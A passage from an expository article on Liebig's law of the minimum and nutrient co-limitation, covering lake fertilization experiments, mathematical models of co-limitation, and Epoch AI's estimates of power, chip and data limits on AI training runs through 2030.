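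The finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out a moderate decline, which could easily have been missed because average biomass varied from 1.5 g per cubic metre in 1996 to 39 g in 1982. The low value resulted from the researchers adding pike, not from fertilizer. The pike wiped out the minnows, and without minnows to eat them, water fleas multiplied and grazed down the algae. Even a moderate decline, though, would not support the idea that nitrogen fertilizer kept the lake green. *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake* (Higgins, Paterson and colleagues, 2018) followed the lake to 2013 and found no decline in biomass and about 20 times as much phytoplankton as in four unfertilized lakes nearby.

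Higgins and colleagues also traced how the limiting nutrient changes within a year. In spring, nutrient ratios indicated moderate shortages of both nitrogen and phosphorus. Nitrogen fixers then became dominant and supplied 69 to 86% of the nitrogen entering the surface water while the bloom developed. From then until autumn, the ratios indicated a shortage of phosphorus. A week-long bottle test would therefore give different results in different months. In *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, Schindler (2012) imagines visiting scientists who test the lake in midsummer without knowing its history. They would find extreme nitrogen limitation and recommend reducing nitrogen pollution, even though the lake receives none.

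This helps explain why limitation by nitrogen, or by nitrogen and phosphorus together, was so common in the pooled freshwater experiments. The plankton experiments among them were usually too short for nitrogen fixers to take over. However, longer experiments do not necessarily show limitation by a single nutrient, since Harpole and colleagues found independent co-limitation more often in them.

### Phosphorus alone or both nutrients

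According to Schindler (2016), the whole-lake experiments were one of the main reasons governments widely adopted phosphorus control in the 1970s. Critics later argued that this policy was too narrow. In 2008, William Lewis and Wayne Wurtsbaugh wrote that the phosphorus "paradigm" had eroded, pointing out that fertilized lakes in the Ontario experiments had more chlorophyll with both nitrogen and phosphorus than with phosphorus alone.

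Schindler replied that Lake 261, the lake given phosphorus alone, had received much less phosphorus than the others, and for only four years. During that time its phytoplankton at least doubled and were probably still increasing. He cited Lake 302 as a test of nitrogen alone. One of its basins got nitric acid for six years, and the other got sulphuric acid for comparison. Nitrate built up to several hundred micrograms per litre, but chlorophyll stayed about the same in both basins. His reply removes Lake 261 as evidence for nitrogen control, but four years of rising phytoplankton do not prove that phosphorus alone would eventually have produced as many algae as both nutrients.

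Scott and McCarthy (2010) examined the Lake 227 data in *Nitrogen fixation may not balance the nitrogen pool in lakes over timescales*. They found that total nitrogen and chlorophyll fell after 1990 and that phytoplankton biomass fell steadily from 1997 to 2005. They concluded that nitrogen fixation had not made up for the lost fertilizer and that managers could reduce eutrophication by controlling nitrogen along with phosphorus.

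Nitrogen did fall, but only to about its level in the early 1970s, when the lake was getting around 300 kg of nitrogen a year. Chlorophyll is a poor guide to the mass of algae here because algae short of nitrogen contain less of it, so it can fall while their mass stays the same. (The bottle experiments at sea, which mostly measured chlorophyll, have the same problem.) The decline in biomass is stronger evidence, but it covers nine years that began just after the lake lost its fish, and Higgins and colleagues found no lasting decline in the longer record.

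Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria may make up less of the nitrogen shortage in other lakes. Paerl (2016) argues that fixation cannot always meet a lake's needs, because sediments keep releasing old phosphorus while denitrification keeps removing nitrogen. Such a lake could stay short of nitrogen permanently. Some of the worst blooms also consist of cyanobacteria that cannot fix nitrogen, such as *Microcystis*. *Mitigating eutrophication and toxic cyanobacterial blooms in large lakes* (Paerl, Havens and colleagues, 2019) links the spread of these non-fixing species to rising nitrogen pollution. Schindler expects that reducing nitrogen would bring the fixers back.

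The best case for controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus comes from Müggelsee, a shallow lake in Berlin. Schindler had insisted on evidence from whole lakes over long periods, and Shatwell and Köhler (2018), in *Decreased nitrogen loading controls summer cyanobacterial blooms without promoting nitrogen‐fixing taxa*, provided a 37-year record. Nitrogen inputs fell by 79%, and phosphorus inputs also fell. Nitrogen fixers' share of the summer phytoplankton fell from 36% to 14%, and total fixation did not change, so fixers did not make up for the lost nitrogen. The lake's sediment releases a lot of phosphorus in summer while nitrogen escapes into the air, which the Berlin freshwater institute IGB describes as typical of shallow lakes.

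Müggelsee is good evidence that nitrogen fixers do not always compensate. It is weaker evidence for Shatwell and Köhler's further claim that controlling phosphorus alone would have worked less well, because nitrogen and phosphorus inputs both fell and there was no control lake. Schindler had warned that cutting both nutrients at once makes it impossible to tell which cut helped. He cites a review of 35 lakes in which cutting phosphorus inputs usually reduced algae. Some of those lakes also received less nitrogen, but he saw little sign that they recovered faster.

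The Lake 227 experiment cannot settle this question either. It tested whether cutting nitrogen helps while phosphorus pollution continues, but most managers want to know whether cutting nitrogen helps in addition to cutting phosphorus. Schindler quotes an estimate that controlling both nutrients in the Baltic to meet European rules would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone.

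Adding a nutrient is also a poor test of what happens when people remove it. In 1974 Schindler expected lakes to recover "simply and swiftly" because his experimental lakes had done so, but their sediments had received extra phosphorus for only a few years. The sediment of a shallow lake that has taken in sewage for decades can supply 90% of the phosphorus that enters the water in summer. Most of the 35 lakes took 10 to 15 years to settle at a new level, and some lakes elsewhere have taken up to 40. A manager who stops monitoring after five years may wrongly conclude that phosphorus was not the limiting nutrient.

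Another argument for controlling nitrogen is that it protects coastal waters. Algae that run out of phosphorus first leave nitrogen unused in the lake, and rivers carry it to coasts, where nitrogen is often the scarcer nutrient. Conley, Paerl and colleagues (2009), in *Controlling Eutrophication*, therefore call for reductions in both nutrients for most coastal waters. This argument can hold even if Schindler is right about every lake. He also doubts the coastal evidence, much of which comes from bottles and tanks, and points to the brackish Stockholm archipelago, where chlorophyll fell by about half after sewage works removed phosphorus alone.

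Policy has moved towards the critics. The Society for Freshwater Science (2018) supports limits on both nutrients, and *A Review of the Effect of Trace Metals on Freshwater Cyanobacterial Growth* (Facey, Apte and Mitrovic, 2019) describes control of nitrogen or of both nutrients as increasingly common. Researchers still disagreed in 2025. In May, *Nitrogen reduction rapidly reverses eutrophication in shallow phosphorus-rich lakes and reservoirs* (Scott, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) presented a five-year experiment in artificial ponds. Like the Lake 227 team, the researchers added both nutrients and then stopped adding nitrogen while continuing to add phosphorus, but they reported a rapid recovery. Two months later, *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* (Garner, Taranu and colleagues, 2025) again described the Lake 227 experiment as showing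 that nitrogen control does not work.

Both results may be correct for their own kind of water. Lake 227 is 10 metres deep and its water stays for years, so fixed nitrogen can accumulate. Shallow water over rich sediment may lose nitrogen faster than nitrogen fixation can replace it. On present evidence, cutting phosphorus is the safer first step in most lakes, and also cutting nitrogen is most likely to help in shallow lakes with a lot of accumulated phosphorus.

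### Meadows and tundra

Clover can add nitrogen to a meadow, as cyanobacteria do to a lake, because bacteria in its roots fix nitrogen. The Park Grass experiment at Rothamsted has run since 1856. On plots that got phosphorus, potassium and other minerals but no nitrogen, clover and its relatives spread, and the hay gained nitrogen that nobody had applied. Nitrogen fertilizer made the grasses grow tall and crowd out the clover. On plots without lime, repeated doses of ammonium sulphate also made the soil very acidic and left only a few species of grass. A plot's yield after a century therefore reflects acidity and lost species as well as nitrogen supply.

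Harvesting hay also removes potassium from the soil. Five tonnes of hay with 1.8% potassium contain 90 kg. If one hectare of soil held 900 kg within reach of the roots and nothing replaced it, the supply would last for ten such harvests. A meadow that at first responded strongly to nitrogen could then stop responding because potassium had become the limiting nutrient. Liebig had warned Lawes of much the same thing. The law of the minimum could hold in every year of such a trial even if the limiting nutrient changed between the beginning and the end.

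Tundra plants grow slowly, so the mix of species can take many years to respond to added nutrients. In 2001 Gaius Shaver and colleagues reported that adding nitrogen and phosphorus for 15 years had raised aboveground growth in Alaskan tundra about two and a half times. A single shrub, the dwarf birch, had replaced a mixture of sedges, evergreen shrubs and mosses. The researchers added the two nutrients together, so the result does not show which mattered more. The size of the response depended on the birch, and a trial of one or two summers would mostly have measured the plants it later replaced.

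## Mathematical explanations of why several nutrients limit growth at once

Even if growth strictly follows the law of the minimum within each plant, patch of soil or species, an experimenter can still measure co-limitation in the plant, field or community. Ecologists and economists have worked out several explanations, which differ in how quickly co-limitation should appear and what would remove it. Another model, the synthesizing unit, does not assume a strict minimum even for a single cell.

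### Shifting effort from one shortage to another

*Resource limitation in plants* (Bloom, Chapin and Mooney, 1985) compares a plant to a firm. A firm that spends its budget well gets the same return from the last dollar it spends on each input, because otherwise it could gain by moving money from one to another. A plant mainly invests carbon, which it can put into roots to get more nitrogen or into leaves to get more carbon. In Gorban and colleagues' summary of the argument, a plant should likewise adjust its allocation until the same investment in any resource brings the same growth. All resources then limit growth equally. Ecologists call this the multiple limitation hypothesis.

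A small example shows how it works under a strict minimum. A plant needs two nutrients, *x* and *y*, and grows by

growth = min(2*x*, *y*)

The organism has 9 units of effort, and each unit obtains one unit of either nutrient. If it splits its effort evenly, it gets 4.5 of each and grows by 4.5, with half of its *x* unused. The best split is 3 units for *x* and 6 for *y*, which gives growth of 6 and uses all of both nutrients.

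An experimenter gives the plant 3 extra units of *x*. If the plant's effort is fixed at 3 units for *x* and 6 for *y*, it has 6 units of each nutrient and still grows by 6. If it can move its effort, it puts 1 unit into *x* and 8 into *y*, so it has 4 units of *x* and 8 of *y* and grows by 8. The table gives the results for all four treatments.

| Plant | Nothing added | 3 of *x* | 3 of *y* | 3 of each | Pattern |
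|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, fixed effort | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Single limitation |
| Best split, fixed effort | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| Best split, movable effort | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | Independent co-limitation |

All three rows use the same growth formula. In the middle row, a plant that divides its effort well creates the close balance behind simultaneous co-limitation, so the balance need not be a coincidence.

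Shifting effort from *x* to *y* raises growth only up to a point. In the bottom row, growth is two thirds of the total of effort and gifts until the gift of *x* reaches 4.5 units. At that point, all the effort goes into *y*, growth is 9, and more *x* adds nothing.

The example also suggests that a trial that ends before the plants have adjusted would produce the results in the middle row, and a longer trial those in the bottom row. This may be one reason why independent co-limitation was more common in the longer of the pooled experiments.

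### The law of the minimum paradox

Gorban and colleagues model an organism facing any number of harmful factors, including nutrient shortages. Each factor exerts some pressure on the organism, and under the law of the minimum only the greatest pressure matters. The organism has a limited internal resource that it can use to reduce any of the pressures. They prove that it does best by reducing the greatest pressure until it equals the next greatest, then reducing those two together until they equal the third, and so on until the resource runs out.

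If the pressures are 10, 7 and 4 and the organism has 7 units of resource, it uses 3 units to lower the 10 to 7. It then splits the remaining 4 equally between the two factors at 7, which leaves pressures of 5, 5 and 4. With 12 units it can lower all three to 3. Gorban and colleagues compare this to a cooper who always repairs the shortest stave of a barrel, which makes the staves more even. They call the result the law of the minimum paradox because, if organisms obey the law, adaptation makes several factors equally important, and this makes the law hard to observe.

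The proof is simple, but its assumptions are open to doubt. It requires that organisms use the resource optimally and that a single resource works against every factor. Hans Selye, who studied stress in rats, proposed such a resource and called it adaptation energy, but never managed to measure it. Gorban and colleagues treat it as a pool of resources that the organism can exchange for one another, within limits. Carbon fits that description fairly well when a plant divides it between roots and leaves, but less well when the plant must divide it between collecting phosphorus and collecting potassium, because a bigger root system collects more of both.

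Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation*, cite water fleas as direct evidence. On an unbalanced diet, the fleas absorb less of the nutrients in excess and more of the scarce one, which leads to co-limitation. The other evidence is less direct. If one factor limits every member of a stressed group, many of their traits should vary together. Gorban and colleagues compared 26 compounds in the needles of Scots pines 10 km from a coal power station with those in an unpolluted stand. The strong correlations between compounds added up to 17.3 near the power station and 3.8 in the other stand, although the average composition hardly differed. This agrees with the theory, but uneven exposure to pollution could produce such correlations whether or not the trees obeyed Liebig's law.

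### A test with duckweed

Rubio, Zhu and Lynch (2003), in *A Critical Test of the Two Prevailing Theories of Plant Response*, tested the multiple limitation hypothesis against the law of the minimum. They used duckweed, a small floating plant that multiplied its dry weight 6 to 10 times in the six days of the experiment and so had time to adjust. They measured how growth responded to nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and magnesium separately, with everything else in good supply. Then, for each pair of the four nutrients, they grew duckweed at every combination of five doses of each, using 750 dishes in all.

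This gave 60 curves, each showing growth against the dose of one nutrient with the dose of another held fixed. Rubio and colleagues classified a curve as multiple limitation if growth kept rising across all the doses that had increased it when nothing else was in short supply. They classified it as following Liebig's law if growth levelled off at a lower dose.

| Nutrient increased | Multiple limitation | Law of the minimum | Undefined |
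|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Phosphorus | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Potassium | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Magnesium | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 20 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that neither theory holds for all nutrients. They suggest that plants adjust their growth mainly to obtain carbon, water and nitrogen, and have no separate way to seek each of the other nutrients.

The 17 curves overstate the support for multiple limitation. If the second nutrient is plentiful, growth should keep rising under either theory. Judging by the separate response curves, the second nutrient was actually scarce in only 7 of the 17 cases, and in 6 of those it was potassium. Magnesium can replace potassium in some of its functions, which may explain three of the six. The other three are harder for the law to explain. At the lowest potassium dose and the middle nitrogen dose, the next higher dose of either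 nutrient increased growth significantly, which is independent co-limitation in a single species. (The plants may have run short of nitrogen on some days and potassium on others.)

The reallocation explanation can be tested by experiment. Plants given more of one nutrient should shift roots, enzymes or uptake capacity towards the other, and growth should rise only as they do so. The explanation is wrong for a plant if its growth responds to each nutrient before the plant has shifted anything. It is also wrong if the plant still responds to only one nutrient after ample time to adjust, unless it has already shifted all the effort it can.

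### Harmful factors that amplify each other

Gorban and colleagues also prove a converse, for harmful factors that make each other worse. If the damage from two factors equals the product of their pressures, pressures of 6 and 6 do damage of 36. An organism with 4 units of protection could divide them evenly, which reduces the damage to 4 × 4 = 16, but using all 4 against one factor reduces it to 2 × 6 = 12. For any number of factors that amplify each other in this way, the best plan is to neutralize some completely and at most one partly, and ignore the rest. Adaptation then leaves fewer serious factors, which Gorban and colleagues describe as a move towards the law of the minimum.

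Gorban and colleagues use "limiting" for the largest remaining pressure, which is 6 in the example. In a fertilizer trial, however, the smaller pressure would count as more limiting, because one more unit of protection against it would reduce the damage from 12 to 6, while a unit against the larger pressure would reduce it only to 10.

The converse probably has more to do with poisons and diseases than with nutrients. If two lopsided supplies of nutrients allow equal growth, a supply halfway between them allows at least as much, so organisms benefit from spreading their effort. This holds under a strict law of the minimum and under the smooth formulas for crops. An organism that protected itself evenly against two harms that amplify each other would be evidence against the converse, but in 2021 Gorban and colleagues wrote that the converse still needed a direct experimental test.

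### Spending one nutrient to obtain another

In the examples above, the plant uses a third resource to acquire both nutrients. It can also use one nutrient to acquire the other. Much of the phosphorus in soil is in organic matter, and roots can free it with enzymes called phosphatases. Enzymes are proteins, so making them takes nitrogen.

In an invented case, a plant needs equal amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus, in suitable units. It has 10 units of nitrogen but only 4 of available phosphorus, and each unit of nitrogen that it puts into enzymes frees 2 units of phosphorus. If it puts *e* units into enzymes,

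growth = min(10 − *e*, 4 + 2*e*)

Without enzymes, growth is 4. Growth is greatest at *e* = 2, where both terms equal 8. It rises to 10 with 3 more units of nitrogen, to 9 with 3 more of phosphorus, and to 11 with both. Either nutrient alone increases growth, and nitrogen increases it more, although phosphorus was scarcer to begin with.

This explanation works in only one direction. If the plant has 4 units of nitrogen and 10 of phosphorus, it gains nothing by making the enzymes, and its growth is 4 however much phosphorus it gets. The explanation based on effort that can go to either nutrient works in both directions. The marine algae that need zinc to acquire carbon are a similar case to the plant, but their link between nutrients is a single enzyme inside the cell.

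A plant needs carbon to grow the roots that take up nitrogen, and nitrogen to grow the leaves that capture carbon, so a shortage of either reduces its uptake of the other. Gleeson and Tilman (1992), in *Plant allocation and the multiple limitation hypothesis*, argued that the fittest plant takes up no resource in excess. But Rubio and colleagues point out that nitrogen was the only mineral nutrient in the early work on the hypothesis. Gleeson and Tilman expected multiple limitation to be less likely where the same root growth brings in several resources together.

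Because plants take time to build roots and enzymes, *A Model of Multiple‐Element Limitation for Acclimating Vegetation* (Rastetter and Shaver, 1992) models vegetation that continually adjusts its capacity to take up each element to return to an optimal ratio. The paper compares short-term and long-term responses to a change in supply. A fertilized plot could show one limiting nutrient in its first summer and two some years later, without any new species moving in.

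An experimenter could test the phosphatase example by removing the locked-up phosphorus from the soil, or by using a mutant plant that cannot make the enzyme. If extra nitrogen still increased growth while phosphorus was scarce, the enzyme could not be the reason. If the explanation is right, plants should also make more phosphatase when they get nitrogen and less when they get phosphorus.

### Averages over uneven ground

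Plants that never adjust can also appear co-limited if the experimenter measures many of them together. For example, one plot might have 4 units of nitrogen and 8 of phosphorus, and another 8 of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus. Each plot's yield equals the smaller of its two amounts.

| Treatment | Plot with (4, 8) | Plot with (8, 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 of nitrogen | 8 | 4 | 6 |
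| 4 of phosphorus | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The average responds to either nutrient, which is independent co-limitation, but neither plot does.

Berck and Helfand worked out the general case in a 1990 article. Let *n* be the yield that nitrogen would allow, the same everywhere in a field, and let the yield that phosphorus would allow vary from patch to patch. Extra nitrogen helps only in the patches where nitrogen is the limiting nutrient, so the slope of the field's average yield against *n* equals the share of the field in those patches. This share shrinks gradually as the farmer adds nitrogen, so the curve bends gradually instead of having a corner.

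The exact curve depends on how phosphorus varies. If every patch has enough for 5 tonnes, the average yield is min(*n*, 5). If the patches range evenly from 0 to 10 tonnes, it is

*Y* = *n* − *n*²/20

up to *n* = 10, which is a quadratic. If the yields that phosphorus allows follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 tonnes, so that poor patches are common and very rich ones rare, then

*Y* = 5(1 − e^(−*n*/5))

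This is Mitscherlich's curve, derived from plants that all obey Liebig's law. A third distribution, the Pareto, gives the power function that economists call Cobb–Douglas.

Uneven phosphorus also lowers the harvest. With enough nitrogen for 5 tonnes, the three fields yield 5, 3.75 and 3.2 tonnes, although their average phosphorus is the same. Patches short of phosphorus yield less, and patches with extra phosphorus cannot make up the loss because nitrogen limits them.

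Fields are uneven. Berck and Helfand cite a soil survey that found large differences in how fast water moved through land that looked uniform, and studies of sprinklers that watered unevenly. Differences between plants have a similar effect: if some need more nitrogen per gram of growth than others, the average is again a smooth curve. Labour can also smooth the curve, because a farmer who divides a day's work well between watering and fertilizing relieves both shortages at once.

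An older comparison by the economist Richard Perrin also fits this account. Fertilizer advice from the plateau formula was slightly more profitable than advice from a quadratic when detailed information about each soil was available, but the quadratic's advice was much more profitable when only average soil data were available.

If averaging explains the smooth curves, the corner should get sharper as plots get smaller and more uniform, and it should be fully sharp in a well-mixed culture of identical cells. The smooth response of *Escherichia coli* to glucose and ammonium in the laboratory therefore needs another explanation. The evidence from crops is less clear. Berck and Helfand assumed that single plots follow the law, partly because Grimm and colleagues had found that it fitted trial data well. Ten years later, Berck and colleagues rejected the law for eight of twelve sets of trial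 plots. Averaging can still explain those eight if the soil varied enough within each plot, but someone would have to measure that variation, since assuming suitable variation could explain any smooth curve. Researchers can use Berck and Helfand's mathematics to work out the distribution that a given curve implies and compare it with soil samples.

### Changes in the mix of species

Species with different needs can also produce co-limitation in uniform surroundings. Suppose species A needs 3 units of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus for each unit of biomass, species B needs 1 of nitrogen and 3 of phosphorus, and the water supplies 12 units of each nutrient. Either species alone reaches a biomass of 4 and leaves 8 units of one nutrient unused. Together they reach 3 each, a total of 6, and use up both nutrients.

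If the supply of nitrogen rises by 4 units, A increases to 4.5 and B falls to 2.5, for a total of 7. If phosphorus rises by 4 units instead, A falls to 2.5 and B increases to 4.5, and the total is again 7. With both additions, the total is 8. The community is independently co-limited, while nitrogen alone limits A and phosphorus alone limits B.

The two species can coexist only if different nutrients limit them. Theorists draw a graph with one nutrient on each axis and mark, for each species, the concentrations at which its growth just balances its losses. *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (Marsland, Cui and Mehta, 2019) describes how these lines of zero net growth determine which species can persist. Both populations can hold steady only where their lines cross. Under the law of the minimum, each line is L-shaped, and two such lines cross only where the vertical arm of one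 meets the horizontal arm of the other. At that point, nitrogen limits one species and phosphorus limits the other.

*Does Liebig's law of the minimum scale up from species to communities?* (Danger, Daufresne and colleagues, 2008) combined a model of this kind with an experiment on bacteria in small vessels. Communities adjusted their overall ratio of elements to the ratio in the supply as some species replaced others, but single species did not. This made the whole community co-limited and gave it the greatest possible biomass over a wide range of supply ratios. The result depended on the number of species. In the example with A and B, both persist only if the supply of one nutrient is less than three times that of the other. Beyond that, one species takes over and the community follows Liebig's law as a single plant does. A community whose species have more varied needs can match more extreme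 supply ratios.

Danger and colleagues think their results cast doubt on the law for communities and on ecosystem models that rely on it. The results do not cast doubt on the law for single species, since the model applies it to each one. The experiment is good evidence that species turnover can cause co-limitation, but bacteria in a vessel pass through many generations in days, while meadow plants may need decades to pass through as many.

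A related experiment, *Coexistence of algae and bacteria* (Daufresne, Lacroix and colleagues, 2008), found that nitrogen, phosphorus or both limited the algae, depending on the medium, while organic carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus together limited the bacteria. The two groups coexisted without predators, changing conditions or separate patches of habitat. So species in the same water can differ in what limits them, as this explanation requires.

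Researchers can check whether the proportions of species change as the response develops. In the example, extra nitrogen should make A more common and B rarer. If a community responded to both nutrients while its composition stayed the same, turnover could not be the main cause. Turnover would also not be needed to explain the response if each species, grown alone, responded to both nutrients. Algae and bacteria that can vary their own ratio of elements may well do so.

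### The synthesizing unit

In 1998, the Dutch biologist Bas Kooijman proposed a smooth formula for the growth of single organisms. In his model, an enzyme-like "synthesizing unit" binds one molecule of nutrient A and one of nutrient B, in either order, and can turn them into biomass only once it has bound both.

Let *f*A and *f*B be the average numbers of molecules of A and B that arrive per second, and let *k* be the number of products the unit could make per second if it never had to wait. If it collected A first and only then began to wait for B, the average wait would be 1/*f*A + 1/*f*B. But it waits for both at once, which saves the average time until the earlier of the two arrives, 1/(*f*A + *f*B). The time per product is therefore

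1/*μ* = 1/*k* + 1/*f*A + 1/*f*B − 1/(*f*A + *f*B)

where *μ* is the rate of growth. If all three rates are one per second, each product takes 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 seconds, and growth is 40% of its maximum. Doubling the arrival rate of either nutrient raises growth to 46%, and doubling both raises it to 57%, so the response is both independent and synergistic.

Under the law of the minimum, growth would be 50% of the maximum. The difference arises because molecules arrive at random times. If every molecule took exactly one second to arrive, A and B would arrive together and the law would hold. When arrival times vary, the unit sometimes waits for A and sometimes for B, so faster arrival of either one helps. If one nutrient is very plentiful, the unit almost never waits for it, and the formula becomes Monod's curve for the other.

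*Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (Tang and Riley, 2021) derives this formula and two simpler ones from the law of mass action, the rule that reactions speed up in proportion to the concentrations of the reactants. The synthesizing unit ignores molecules that bind and then detach. The "additive" formula, which is the same as the reciprocal formula for crops, also assumes that the nutrients bind in a fixed order. This removes the last term and gives 33% in the example. The law of the minimum calculates growth for each nutrient as if the other were unlimited, then takes the lower result. Tang and Riley therefore regard the law as the crudest of the three approximations.

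They fitted all three formulas to Droop's measurements of an alga short of phosphorus and vitamin B12, and to a pot experiment in which a sedge, a grass and a cattail got various doses of nitrogen and phosphorus. Each formula has three coefficients to fit. The table shows how closely predicted growth matched measured growth (*R*²).

| Formula | Alga | Marsh plants |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizing unit | 0.82 | 0.93 |
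| Additive | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Law of the minimum | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The results for the alga cannot separate the formulas, because one nutrient was usually much scarcer than the other.

The poor result for the marsh plants probably exaggerates how badly the law of the minimum did. When Tang and Riley used the coefficients they had fitted for the synthesizing unit in the law, its *R*² rose to 0.46 and its average error fell. A formula should fit best with the coefficients fitted for it, so the computer search had probably missed the law's best ones. The law did worst for the second harvest of cattails. The experiment also measured the weight of whole plants after five and seven months, long enough for them to shift growth between roots and leaves. A good fit for the synthesizing unit is therefore weak evidence that growth works like a single enzyme.

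Tang and Riley argue more convincingly that if a model applies the law directly to nutrient uptake, every organism in it must have a fixed ratio of elements, which few real organisms have. They recommend applying the law only to nutrients stored inside cells, as Droop did.

A laboratory could test the synthesizing unit by measuring the half-saturation concentration of each nutrient separately, then growing one species with both nutrients at those concentrations. The synthesizing unit predicts 40% of maximum growth, while Liebig's law predicts 50%. Growth should also respond to either nutrient immediately, before the cells can build new uptake machinery. Growth that stayed near 50% would refute the formula for that species. Rhee's sharp switch between nitrogen and phosphorus limitation in *Scenedesmus* already suggests that Liebig's law fits better there, but Rhee, like Droop, compared the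 strict minimum only with multiplied effects.

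## Estimates of the largest feasible AI training run

In August 2024 the largest AI training runs used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and their size had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI examined whether that growth could last until 2030. Six more years of it would multiply the largest run by 4^6, or about 4,000, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of the largest feasible run matched that trend, with power as the tightest constraint and chips as the next. Epoch AI estimated only what is technically feasible and did not try to predict whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

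### The ceilings for 2030

The ranges in the table are 80% confidence intervals. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most leading developers used in 2024, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the computing power of one H100.

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
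| Data links between sites | 4–20 petabits per second | 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 450 trillion–23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is in the logarithmic middle of the range for linked sites. If that is also the median, the chance that such a run is feasible, considering power alone, is only about 50%. Epoch AI's summary calls a run of this size "very likely" possible. That is too strong unless Epoch AI's supply figures are as conservative as it believes.

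### Power and chips

For power, the ceiling is a product of four numbers:

*C* = *W* × *e* × *u* × *T*

Here *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *W* is the power in watts, *e* is the number of operations a chip can perform per joule, *u* is the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds.

Epoch AI's central estimate of *W* starts from the 40 GW of capacity that American data centres had in 2024. Growth of 15% a year raises this to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The company with the most capacity has a third of that and uses 80% of its share for one run, so the run gets about 8 GW.

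An H100 draws about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, and can perform 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, which makes *e* about 4.7 × 10^12 operations per joule. At 40% utilization, 8 GW is enough for 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP in a 200-day run.

The range for power is wide partly because the capacity left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If American data centres grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only 11 GW would be left for AI, compared with 59 GW if they grew by 20%.

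The estimate for chips replaces *W* and *e* with the number of chips and the speed of each. Sixteen million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for six months perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP. After allowing for competing companies and for the chips that serve users, Epoch AI's median forecast was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

The forecast of chip supply also depends on the scarcest input. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit production, which it thought would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Processors were much less scarce, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. If TSMC devoted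 all its advanced production to AI, and memory and packaging kept pace, the limit set by chip supply would rise to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Both ceilings are based on what suppliers are likely to build, and enough money could raise them. Epoch AI assumed that power would grow only as fast as utilities and analysts predicted, although companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. It estimated that paying for new gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024 and 40% by 2030. The share rises because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing in 2030 and each operation would need a quarter of the power, so each dollar spent on chips would require twice as much power. Transmission lines take longer to build, about ten years, and American projects were waiting five years on average to connect to the grid.

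### Data and delays

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, one of the internal numbers that training adjusts. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, *C* = 6*ND*. Epoch AI used a common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, that a model should have 20 tokens per parameter. Then *N* = *D*/20, and

*C* = 0.3*D*²

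The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, which gives a ceiling of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Because *D* is squared, twice as much data allows a run four times as large. (Developers can also train a bigger model on the same data, less efficiently.)

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, more than all the text on the public web. With text alone, data would run short before power. Epoch AI's expectation that power will run short first depends on how many tokens it counts for images and video. It assumed that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion, but it considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible and called the conversion "an extremely rough guess".

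Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. It estimated that producing enough good synthetic data might take about as much computing as the training itself. In that case, a developer could exceed the data limit but would need roughly twice as much computing for the same run.

The last ceiling comes from steps that have to happen in sequence. A model processes data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. Within a batch, the data pass through the model's layers one after another, and each layer adds a delay while chips exchange results. The shortest possible run lasts

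*T* = *t* × *L* × *D*/*B*

where *t* is the delay per layer, *L* the number of layers and *B* the number of tokens in a batch. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a model with 700 trillion parameters learns from 14 quadrillion tokens in batches of 60 million, or about 230 million batches. With about 900 layers and a delay of 120 microseconds for each, a batch takes a tenth of a second and the run takes a little over nine months. Its size is 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding more chips would not shorten these delays, but larger batches or faster connections would push the ceiling up.

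### Where the model departs from a plain minimum

Epoch AI's power ceiling combines three of the rows in the table:

power ceiling = max(single site, min(linked sites, data links))

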